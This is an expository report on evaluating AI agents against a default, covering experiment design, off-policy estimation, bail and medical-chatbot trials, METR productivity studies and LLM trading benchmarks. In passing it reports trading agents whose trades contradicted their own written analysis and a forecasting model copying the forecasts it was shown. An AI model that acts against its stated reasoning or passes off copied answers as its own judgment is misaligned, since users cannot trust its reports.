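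A sample of 196 disagreements is enough only to show that the gain is above zero. The agent is worth its cost only if the gain exceeds the break-even value, *c*/*d*. If the agent's extra cost is equivalent to 0.005 per case, the break-even gain is 0.1. A true gain of 0.2 is only 0.1 above break-even, half its margin over zero, so showing that the agent is worth its cost takes four times as many disagreements (784), which requires 15,680 cases.

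### Sharing outcomes between policies that agree

Policies that learn as they go are harder to compare than fixed ones. An online shop might use a bandit algorithm to choose which new product to show each visitor. Each choice depends on how earlier visitors responded, so a run with 10,000 visitors is one trial of the algorithm, not 10,000 independent trials. A reliable comparison of two algorithms therefore takes many complete runs of both.

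*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Meng, Chen and Gao, 2026) describes Artificial Replay, a method that reduces the number of real visitors needed to compare two algorithms. The shop runs the first algorithm and records every response. When the second algorithm chooses a product, it receives the next unused response to that product from the first run. The shop shows the product to a real visitor only when the recorded responses to it have run out.

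Artificial Replay provably gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the algorithms. Two separate runs of *T* steps need 2*T* visitors, while Artificial Replay needs *T* plus a number that grows more slowly than *T*, as long as both algorithms learn to choose the best product. Its comparison is also more precise than one from separate runs, because much of the random variation is common to both algorithms.

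Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, extends the idea to more than two policies and to decisions that depend on the details of the case. Two policies share an outcome only if they choose the same action in the same case. For two policies that don't change over time, the expected number of outcomes needed is:

expected outcomes = *T* × (1 + *D*)

Here *D* is the average distance between the two policies, defined the same way as for an agent and its default. With 1,000 cases and a *D* of 0.05, the comparison takes 1,050 outcomes instead of 2,000. For more than two policies, Wen links them in a tree, and each link adds the distance between the two policies it joins.

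Wen tested the method on language models that judged pairs of answers or took a multiple-choice exam. It achieved similar precision to separate runs with roughly 40% to 80% as many outcomes. For a set of search algorithms that learned from clicks, the figure fell from about 80% toward 50% as the algorithms came to agree. The method saves few outcomes if policies rarely agree. It requires that cases arrive independently and that one outcome doesn't affect later cases.

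### Estimating the default's results from logs

Sometimes the agent has already been at work for months and the principal has only a log of its decisions. If the agent's choices were partly random and the principal knows their probabilities, the principal can still use the log to estimate how the default would have done. In the earlier example of complaints without a photo, the agent gives refunds 40% of the time, replacements 30% and refusals 30%, while the default gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The agent gives refunds less often than the default would and refuses more often, so each refund in the log should count 1.5 times and each refusal one third.

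This is inverse-propensity weighting. With π for the agent's probabilities and π₀ for the default's, and with *y_i* as the outcome of case *i*:

default's average ≈ (1/*n*) Σ [π₀(*a_i*|*s_i*) / π(*a_i*|*s_i*)] × *y_i*

The agent takes an action with probability π, and multiplying by the weight π₀/π gives π₀, the default's probability of taking it. As before, refunds are worth $8 to the shop and refusals $15. Suppose replacements are worth $10. In a typical log of 100 complaints, the 40 refunds count as 60, the 30 replacements as 30 and the 30 refusals as 10. The estimate for the default is (60 × 8 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 15) / 100, or $9.30 per complaint. The agent's own average is $10.70, so its gain is $1.40 per complaint, which matches the direct calculation.

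The estimate becomes unreliable when the agent rarely takes the default's action. If the default always gives refunds and the agent does so 1% of the time, a log of 10,000 complaints contains only about 100 useful cases, each with a weight of 100. A few refunds with unusually good or bad outcomes can then change the estimate considerably.

A doubly robust estimate reduces this problem by adding a model that predicts the outcome of each action, *q̂*(*s*,*a*). It starts with the model's prediction for the default and then uses the log to correct the model's errors:

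default's average ≈ (1/*n*) Σ { Σ π₀(*a*|*s_i*) *q̂*(*s_i*,*a*) + [π₀(*a_i*|*s_i*) / π(*a_i*|*s_i*)] × [*y_i* − *q̂*(*s_i*,*a_i*)] }

The inner sum covers every possible action. If the model wrongly values refunds at $9, it predicts $9.90 for the default. But the 40 refunds in the log each turn out $1 worse than predicted, and with a weight of 1.5 they lower the average by $0.60, back to $9.30. If the model is right and the probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero despite the wrong weights. The method works if either the model or the probabilities are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

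Neither method works if the agent's actions never vary. If an agent refuses every complaint without a photo, the log has no refunds to reweight for those complaints, and a model's prediction for such refunds would be a guess that can't be checked against the log. Meng, Chen and Gao point out that some standard bandit algorithms cause the same problem because they choose without randomness. A language model can too, if the principal sets it to always give its most likely answer.

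If the advisor's choice was followed in every disagreement, the log can only set limits on what the default would have achieved. Suppose the advisor refused refunds that the default would have granted. If outcomes lie between $0 and $20 and the refusals averaged $15, the average gain from refusing is between −$5 and $15. This range always includes zero, because the refunds might have turned out exactly as well as the refusals. More cases of the same kind don't narrow it. The principal can avoid the problem by letting the default decide one disagreement in ten, chosen at random, and recording the probability of each choice.

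Logs of human decisions can also omit information that the human used. A loan officer may reject an applicant because of something said in conversation that was never recorded in the file. If that information also predicts failure to repay, weighting the approved applicants to resemble the rejected ones will make the rejected ones look safer than they were. This problem is easier to avoid when software makes the decisions, because the principal can record every input it received.

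### Crediting departures in a sequence

The rule *d* × *g* can fail in a sequence, where one departure affects later decisions. In 2002, the computer scientists Sham Kakade and John Langford published a result, now called the performance difference lemma, that solves this problem. It uses the advantage of an action over the default:

*A*₀(*s*,*a*) = *Q*₀(*s*,*a*) − *V*₀(*s*)

*V*₀(*s*) is the expected total outcome if the default makes every decision from situation *s* onward. *Q*₀(*s*,*a*) is the expected total if the agent takes action *a* first and the default makes every decision after that. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the lemma states:

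agent's expected total − default's expected total = E[Σ *A*₀(*s_t*,*a_t*)]

The sum covers all steps, and the average is over the situations that the agent itself reaches.

To see why, suppose the agent controls the first few steps and then hands over to the default. Letting the agent control one more step changes the expected total by the advantage of its action at that step. If we start with the default in full control and extend the agent's control one step at a time, these changes add up to the difference between the two policies' expected totals.

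If the default is a fixed rule, any step where the agent follows it has an advantage of zero. The difference in expected value between the agent and the default therefore comes entirely from the agent's departures, and equals their expected number times their average advantage. The rule for single decisions also holds for sequences, provided the gain from a departure includes its later consequences.

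Suppose the stock formula would earn a shop $100 over three weeks. In the first week the agent orders extra stock, and if the shop then used the formula for the remaining weeks, the expected total would be $106, so the advantage of that order is $6. In the second week the agent follows the formula, for an advantage of zero. In the third week it overrides the formula and earns $2 less than the formula would have from the same stock. The agent's expected total is 100 + 6 + 0 − 2, or $104. The second week's order may differ from the one the formula would have given if the shop had used it from the start, but the first week's $6 already includes that effect.

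In a simulation, the principal can measure an advantage by copying the situation where the agent departs from the default and trying both actions, with the default finishing the task each time. If the agent finishes instead, the test doesn't measure the advantage. An agent might make a programming mistake that it can easily repair but the default cannot. Under the lemma, the mistake then counts as a large loss and the repair as a large gain. The total is correct, but either figure alone would be misleading about the agent.

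Outside a simulation, the principal usually has to compare whole tasks. The two policies behave identically until the first departure, so the principal can toss the coin at that point and let the chosen policy finish the task. Tasks without a departure can then be left out, but this helps little when tasks are long, because most of them contain one. In the earlier example of 50-step tasks, 64% do, so leaving out the rest reduces the number of tasks needed by only about a third.

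### Judges with and without a risk score

If the default is a person's own judgment, the principal usually can't tell in which cases that person and the advisor disagree, because a judge who has seen a recommendation cannot show what they would have decided without it. The experiment therefore has to randomise access to the advice and compare all the cases with access to all the cases without it.

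*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second rule turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the 1,891 first arrests in the data.

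The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1%) without the assessment and in 232 of 948 (24.5%) with it. Each decision had only two options, so the assessment must have changed at least about 5.6% of decisions, with a standard error of 2 points. The share of people required to pay bail was nearly the same without the assessment (25.2%) as with it (25.6%), so the judge must have become stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

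To judge whether these changes improved the decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have caused no trouble if released. The second kind cannot be observed in any single case. But random assignment makes the share of people who would cause no trouble about the same in both groups, so if more of them are released in one group, unnecessary bail must be lower there by the same amount.

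For example, suppose that 75 of every 100 people would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases 60 of those 75 without the assessment and 63 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 15 to 12. The researchers can see the 60 and the 63 but not the 75, and they don't need it because the reduction is 3 whatever that third number is.

Neither kind of error changed significantly, which is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. A trial of this size can reliably detect only a change of about 7 to 10 percentage points or more in the overall error rate, by a rough calculation that ignores statistical adjustment for the details of each case. If the assessment changed 6% of decisions, the error rate could have fallen by at most 6 points, even if every change had corrected a mistake.

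Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the formula would have done without the judge. The judge decided every case in the experiment, so they could only set limits on the answer, but these were enough to show that the formula would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, when they gave it the same facts about each person. The version published in September 2025 by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has the same conclusions. All of these results use interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

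A larger trial in four Utah counties shows how much the comparison depends on the person who would otherwise decide. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests there. The Utah judges were generally harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Dane County judge was generally more lenient. In Utah, judges required bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases without the assessment and 46.1% with it. (Each place has its own rule for turning scores into recommendations, so the advice differed as well as the judges.)

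Utah is also a good place to estimate results from logs, because the judges decided from files without a hearing. Imai and colleagues obtained everything the judges saw, including police officers' written accounts of the arrests, and used a language model to help adjust for their contents. This makes it more plausible that no hidden reason affected both the decisions and the outcomes. The method still requires each possible decision to have had some chance of being made in every kind of case.

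### Patients with and without a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models as advisors to people without medical training. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance.

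Three randomly chosen groups each used a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, all released in April or May 2024. A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing the right action. They were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition, and the fourth group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

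Some information was lost when participants wrote to the model, and some when they used its replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as in participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

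A test of the models alone would therefore have suggested a large benefit where there was none. Simulated patients would not have revealed the problem either. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the results were better than those from real people and only weakly related to them. The models in this trial are now more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also worked from written descriptions rather than their own symptoms.

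### Why users' own estimates are no substitute

Asking users how much an advisor helps is much cheaper than running an experiment. But a programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measured results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the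 best tools available during the study (February to June 2025).

| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Prediction by economists | −39% |
| Prediction by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect is +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but the programmers' estimate is well outside the interval. After doing the work, they had lowered their predicted speedup by only 4 percentage points.

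The programmers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged this correctly, allowing AI could not have slowed them down, for the same reason that free information never has negative value in Raiffa and Schlaifer's scheme. Becker and colleagues warn that the result applies to people working on large projects they know well, and that it might differ with later models.

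Later AI tools probably did save programmers time. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first study, allowing AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

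METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the experiment, and here the tasks where AI would help most were often missing.

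Some participants also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI, and others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR still uses surveys as a cheap supplement, but warned in a May survey report (METR, 2026) that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving programmers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. A principal can avoid much of this difficulty by running the experiment before people come to depend on the agent and become unwilling to work without it.

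## Do AI trading agents pick well, or only hold the market?

In trading, anyone can look up what the default would have achieved. An investor without an agent can buy an index fund, whose return is public, and a small investor's orders hardly move prices. A trading agent does a fund manager's job, so the comparison with active funds applies literally. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a service in which 3,505 language-model agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days in February and March 2026.

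Comparing an agent's return with the index's doesn't show whether the agent chose well, because it may only have held the kind of stocks that happened to rise.

### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

A factor regression like the one Cremers and Petajisto used for funds can separate these two sources. For a trading agent, it compares daily returns with those of a few cheap portfolios, called factors:

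*R_agent* − *R_bills* = *α* + *β*₁ × market + *β*₂ × size + *β*₃ × growth + *β*₄ × momentum + *ε*

*R_bills* is the return on Treasury bills, which are nearly risk-free short-term U.S. government debt. The market factor is the S&P 500's return minus the return on Treasury bills. The size factor is the return of small companies minus the S&P 500's, and the growth factor is the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, minus the S&P 500's. Momentum is the return of stocks that recently did well minus the return of stocks that recently did poorly. Each *β* measures how strongly the agent's returns move with a factor, *α* is the average return that the factors don't explain, and *ε* is daily noise.

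Suppose the S&P 500 beats Treasury bills by 10 percentage points in a year, the Nasdaq 100 beats the S&P 500 by 5, and an agent beats Treasury bills by 7. If the agent's market *β* is 0.5, its growth *β* is 0.2 and its other two *β*s are zero, these exposures account for 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 points of its return. The investor could have earned those 6 points from index funds at almost no cost, so only the remaining point is alpha.

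A single run gives a poor estimate of alpha because stock prices are noisy. In the runs described below, each about a year long, alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2% a year. An agent's alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be statistically significant, far more than successful fund managers achieve. A true alpha of 2% a year would be worth paying for, but would take about 50 years of equally noisy returns to become barely significant.

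### How rta-bench-1 works

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models on three periods of U.S. stock-market history. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising market (January 2 to November 11, 2026), a slow decline (2022), and a crash followed by a rebound (2020).

Each agent starts with $100,000 and chooses among 56 large American companies. It can hold at most ten at once, and it cannot borrow or bet on falling prices. After every fifth trading day, it receives market indicators, its current holdings, and each company's price history and recent headlines. Its orders execute at the next morning's opening prices, with trading costs deducted, and uninvested cash earns the Treasury-bill return.

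Wang withheld each headline until after the minute it was published. Many earlier tests matched news to prices by date alone, so an agent deciding at the 4 p.m. close could also see that evening's news. To measure the effect, Wang used the 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a stock after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date and trades were priced at the close, but lost 0.07% with correct publication times and trades at the next open.

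An agent may also remember the test period from its training data. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and "blind", with codes instead of company names, numbered days instead of dates, and rescaled prices. There were 48 blind runs and 43 named ones. Three models traded each period with three random seeds, while the three Claude models used only one.

The models had memorized some past stock moves. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. The correlation was 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. But real names did not noticeably improve the agents' choice of stocks. Across 43 matched pairs of runs, the runs with real names returned 1.3 points more on average, and their market *β* was 0.21 higher, so the agents mostly just held more of the market.

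### Returns, alpha and cash

The average returns in the blind runs, in percent, were:

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
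| All 56 stocks equally | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

All six models did better than the S&P 500 fund in 2022, but mainly because they held so much cash. On an average day that year, they had only 44% of their money in stocks. They also held a lot of cash when the market rose (57% in stocks in 2026 and 49% in 2020), so the 2022 result is not evidence that they foresaw the decline. An investor could have had the same protection by putting half their money in an index fund and half in Treasury bills.

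The agents changed their cash holdings at the wrong times in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at its low on March 23, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. The average alpha over all runs, which is much more precise than any single run's estimate, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. This is fairly good evidence against a useful positive alpha in these three markets. The regression assumes constant exposures over each period, so badly timed moves into and out of cash also lower alpha, and the negative average doesn't necessarily mean that the agents chose bad stocks.

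In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, based on the sizes of the parts and ignoring their signs. For example, if exposures add 7 points and alpha subtracts 2, the exposures' share is 7/9, or 78%.

A trend-following rule, which buys and sells on moving averages of past prices, earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. But it was one of five textbook rules Wang tested, and the other four earned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, so an investor would have had to choose the right one in advance. The trend rule's return isn't split into exposure and alpha either, so it may also have come from exposure, particularly to momentum.

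Returns also varied a lot between runs of the same model. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 points apart, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%. A seller who showed only the best of these could say the agent beat the S&P 500 by 4 points, although the other five runs trailed it.

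### Comparing each decision with a random stock

A run has only one final return but often more than a hundred decisions, so Wang also tested the decisions themselves:

1. Score each purchase by how much the stock beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days, starting from the price at which the order went through. For a sale, reverse the sign, so that selling a stock that then lags counts as a success.
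2. Replace the stock in every decision with a random other stock from the same sector. Keep the day and the direction, so a bank bought on a Monday becomes another financial company bought on that Monday.
3. Calculate the average score of these random decisions, and repeat the process 1,000 times.
4. Find the agent's percentile among the 1,000 random versions.

An agent with no skill at choosing stocks within sectors would average the 50th percentile, and the 91 runs averaged the 54th. Even if the runs were independent, that would be only about 1.3 standard errors above 50. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance. Wang also replaced the stocks in whole portfolios while keeping the amounts held each day the same. The agents' returns then averaged the 48th percentile among portfolios from the same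 sectors, and the 55th among portfolios from any sector.

Comparing an agent with random decisions also removes a bias in the list of stocks. The 56 companies are among the largest today, so most of them did well in the past. That is why holding all of them equally returned 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the S&P 500 fund's return. Any agent restricted to this list looks good next to the index, but random decisions from the same list have the same advantage.

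The bias weakens one of Wang's other conclusions, that the agents sold too early. The stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days, with a t-statistic of 2.2. But over the three periods, the average stock on the list beat the fund by roughly 0.2% per five days. The roughly 0.1% difference between the sold stocks and the list average could easily be due to chance. The stocks the agents bought beat the fund by 0.18%, no better than the list average.

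The random comparison doesn't measure whether the agent held cash at the right times, because the random versions keep the agent's timing. The regression measures something different, since good timing could also have produced a significant alpha, but neither method found skill.

### Removing and swapping the headlines

Wang's second test of judgment changed the information that the agents received. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded all three periods blind with three seeds each, which gives 18 runs. Wang then repeated each run in two ways:

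- No headlines. The agent received the same prices and indicators but no news.
- Swapped headlines. Each company with news received the headlines of another company, rewritten to carry its own code. The agent still received the usual kind and amount of news, but about the wrong company.

If reading the news helped the agents, both changes should have made their results worse. The differences from the original runs, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

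| | Total return | Average five-day score per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Swapped headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, but the headlines may still have been useful. The first interval includes a benefit of up to 3.4 points per period, or $3,400 on a $100,000 account, which could easily pay for a news service. In the comparison with swapped headlines, the best estimate is that the correct news added 2.2 points.

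The scores per decision are stronger evidence, and they were slightly better without the correct news. Based on the intervals, correct news improved scores by at most 0.08 points per decision compared with no news, and 0.05 compared with swapped news. But the 18 pairs cover only two models and three markets, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest.

The headlines changed what the agents bought but did not make their choices better. The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the original runs. In the wider set of 91 runs, all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock if its news was more positive. But how positive the news was had almost no relation to the stock's return over the next five days (a rank correlation of 0.004).

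One reason is that the price had usually moved before the agents could trade. When Wang matched news by date and measured from that day's close, bad earnings news seemed to be followed by a 0.79% fall relative to the S&P 500 fund. Measured from the next opening price after publication, the fall was only 0.08%, so even a perfect reader of the headlines could have gained little. The test therefore shows more about the value of day-old public news than about how well language models understand it.

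News might still reduce risk. The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines (0.2 to 1.5) and 0.6 points larger with swapped headlines (−0.4 to 1.4). Because only the first difference is significant, Wang concludes that the headlines' content did not matter for risk, but the two estimates are too similar to support that. The first may also be a chance result, since Wang compared seven measures of risk.

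### Agents that beat the index

In several other tests, some agents earned more than the market. The clearest case is KTD-Fin, a benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Ten agents traded shares of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. Some used stronger models than Wang's, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The benchmark hid all names and dates, and the agents received price data but no news.

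In one check, hiding a stock's ticker changed a model's decision. With the ticker, the model recommended buying the company as a "defensive blue-chip". Given the same numbers without it, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

Five of the ten agents beat the index, which returned 36.9%. To find out why, the researchers ran a regression each day across all the stocks, estimating how much of each stock's return came from the market and from nine style characteristics, such as volatility and recent gains. What remained was specific to the stock. Weighting these leftovers by an agent's holdings gives its selection alpha. For the five agents that beat the index, the contributions in percentage points were:

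| | Market | Styles | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |

On these figures, the agents beat the index because they held investment styles that did well. The other five agents had selection alphas between −13.7 and −77.8. The four worst also traded far more than the rest.

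Even if choosing the right style counts as a skill, an investor would not have needed a language model for it. The researchers also trained 18 conventional statistical models on earlier price data, and six of the eight whose results they highlight beat the index. One of these, a standard machine-learning method called LightGBM, returned 66.2%, more than GPT-5.5's 61.3%. The attribution has no standard errors, so it is unclear whether the selection alphas closest to zero are statistically distinguishable from zero.

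### Longer tests of earlier agents

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retested FinMem and FinAgent, two agents with previously reported success. Each had been tested for six months on five or six stocks. FinMem's designers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. Li and colleagues repeated that test and got gains of 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both were still much better than holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%.

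The advantage mostly disappeared in a wider test. The test used FINSABER, a framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and draws stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that were later delisted. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%. The models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped them.

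Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent had the highest, at 6.6% a year on stocks chosen for their recent gains, with a p-value of 0.35. The regression controlled only for market exposure, so part of that 6.6% may come from momentum.

In both FINSABER and rta-bench-1, the agents invested too cautiously in rising markets, but the results differ for falling ones. The rta-bench-1 agents lost less than the index in 2022 because they held cash. In FINSABER's bear markets, the two agents had worse risk-adjusted returns than buying and holding. The agents have different designs, and FINSABER's traded one stock at a time, so caution in falling markets doesn't seem to be a general property of language models.

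### Recent data and live trading

The simplest way to rule out memory is to test agents on events after their training. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days from March to June 2025. Holding equal amounts of all 20 returned 0.4%, and eight of the models beat that, with returns of 1.1% to 2.5%.

The agents could not have memorized these results, but their returns may partly reflect market or style exposure, because Chen and colleagues did not separate it out. They also did not deduct trading costs. The results depended on the period, too. All the agents trailed the equal-weight portfolio from January to April 2025 and beat it from May to August.

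Chen and colleagues also removed the news. Without it, Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, returned 1.4% instead of 1.9%, which they took as evidence that news was important. But the difference could easily be chance, because Kimi-K2's returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs and each figure is an average of only a few runs. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Wang's.

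Live tests also rule out leaked news, because future headlines don't exist yet when the agent trades. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models over 50 trading days from August to October 2025. All 21 gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on American stocks, but these results are not corrected for market exposure. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 17 of the 21 lost money.

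Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were guessing at random by recalculating each agent's returns as if it had made every decision a few days later. They reasoned that a delay should hurt an agent only if its decisions respond to current conditions. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about 2%. In stocks, they made almost no difference, and a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents do not act at random. That may be true in stocks, but the test gives little reason to think that the timing of the agents' stock trades improved their returns.

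Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, tested AI trading agents over a simulated year and four weeks of live trading without real money. After realistic trading costs, the agents beat cautious baselines but did not clearly beat the index. The agents' trades also often did not follow their own written analysis. Qu and Chen cite an audit in which only one of 19 main studies of trading agents stated an explicit model of trading costs.

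*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more impressive live result, but it isn't evidence about language models. The system's practice account earned 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. Language-model analysts were supposed to advise a program that buys recent winners, but during this period the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the analysts' reports. In later simulations, versions with the language models switched on also beat the index. However, holding a constant amount of cash gave about the same return as letting the models' market views set the amount.

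### Large departures without a reward

These agents are not closet indexers. In rta-bench-1, an agent could hold at most ten companies, and it kept about half its money in cash. Its overlap with the index can't exceed those companies' combined weight in the index. If that weight is below 40%, the agent's Active Share is above 60%, the usual cut-off for a closet index fund. The agents' returns also moved differently from the index. In the median run, all four factors together explained only 66% of the variation in daily returns.

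In the terms used for other agents, these trading agents have a high *d* and a *g* that is close to zero or negative. A closet indexer's investors lose roughly the fee. An investor with one of these agents pays for the model and the extra trading, and also risks trailing the index with no expected reward for taking that risk. Telling such an agent to be more active would not help, because it is already very active.

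The agents were good at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash if the market looked uncertain or risky, its average stock holding fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six test pairs. None of the rules Wang tried with this model improved its stock picks. A short program could follow the same cash rule at almost no cost, so this ability is useful mainly when the instructions are hard to turn into code.

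### Would stronger models do better?

Wang's six models are small or mid-size, and none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Among the models tested, general ability was only weakly linked to trading results. In LiveTradeBench, models' ratings from users of a chatbot comparison site had a correlation of only 0.05 with their stock returns. The best selection alpha in KTD-Fin, from Claude Opus 4.7, was only about zero. *StockBench* found no consistent advantage for models trained to reason at length. But the samples are short, so noise could hide a moderate advantage. Results for these models are also weak evidence about much more capable ones.

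Short live contests are unlikely to settle the question, because a month of returns is even weaker evidence of alpha than a year of returns. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about 30 days in April and May 2026. The models that earned the most were not always the ones that used their tools best.

The tests also cover only a narrow kind of trading. Most involve large companies, whose prices react to public news within hours or less. Prices of small companies react more slowly, which may leave more time to profit from reading the news well. Wang's agents had no private data or research tools, and could not trade within minutes of a headline. An agent with any of these advantages might do better, but its seller would need to test it against an index fund, a basic trend rule, and a simple statistical model given the same data.

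## Does the advisor know anything its principal does not?

An AI forecaster can score well just by repeating a forecast that its user already has. In ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, language models estimate the probabilities of future events. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and in one version of the test the models see a recent forecast from the site. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.) In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the most accurate model on these questions. But its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the ones it saw, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were exact copies, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

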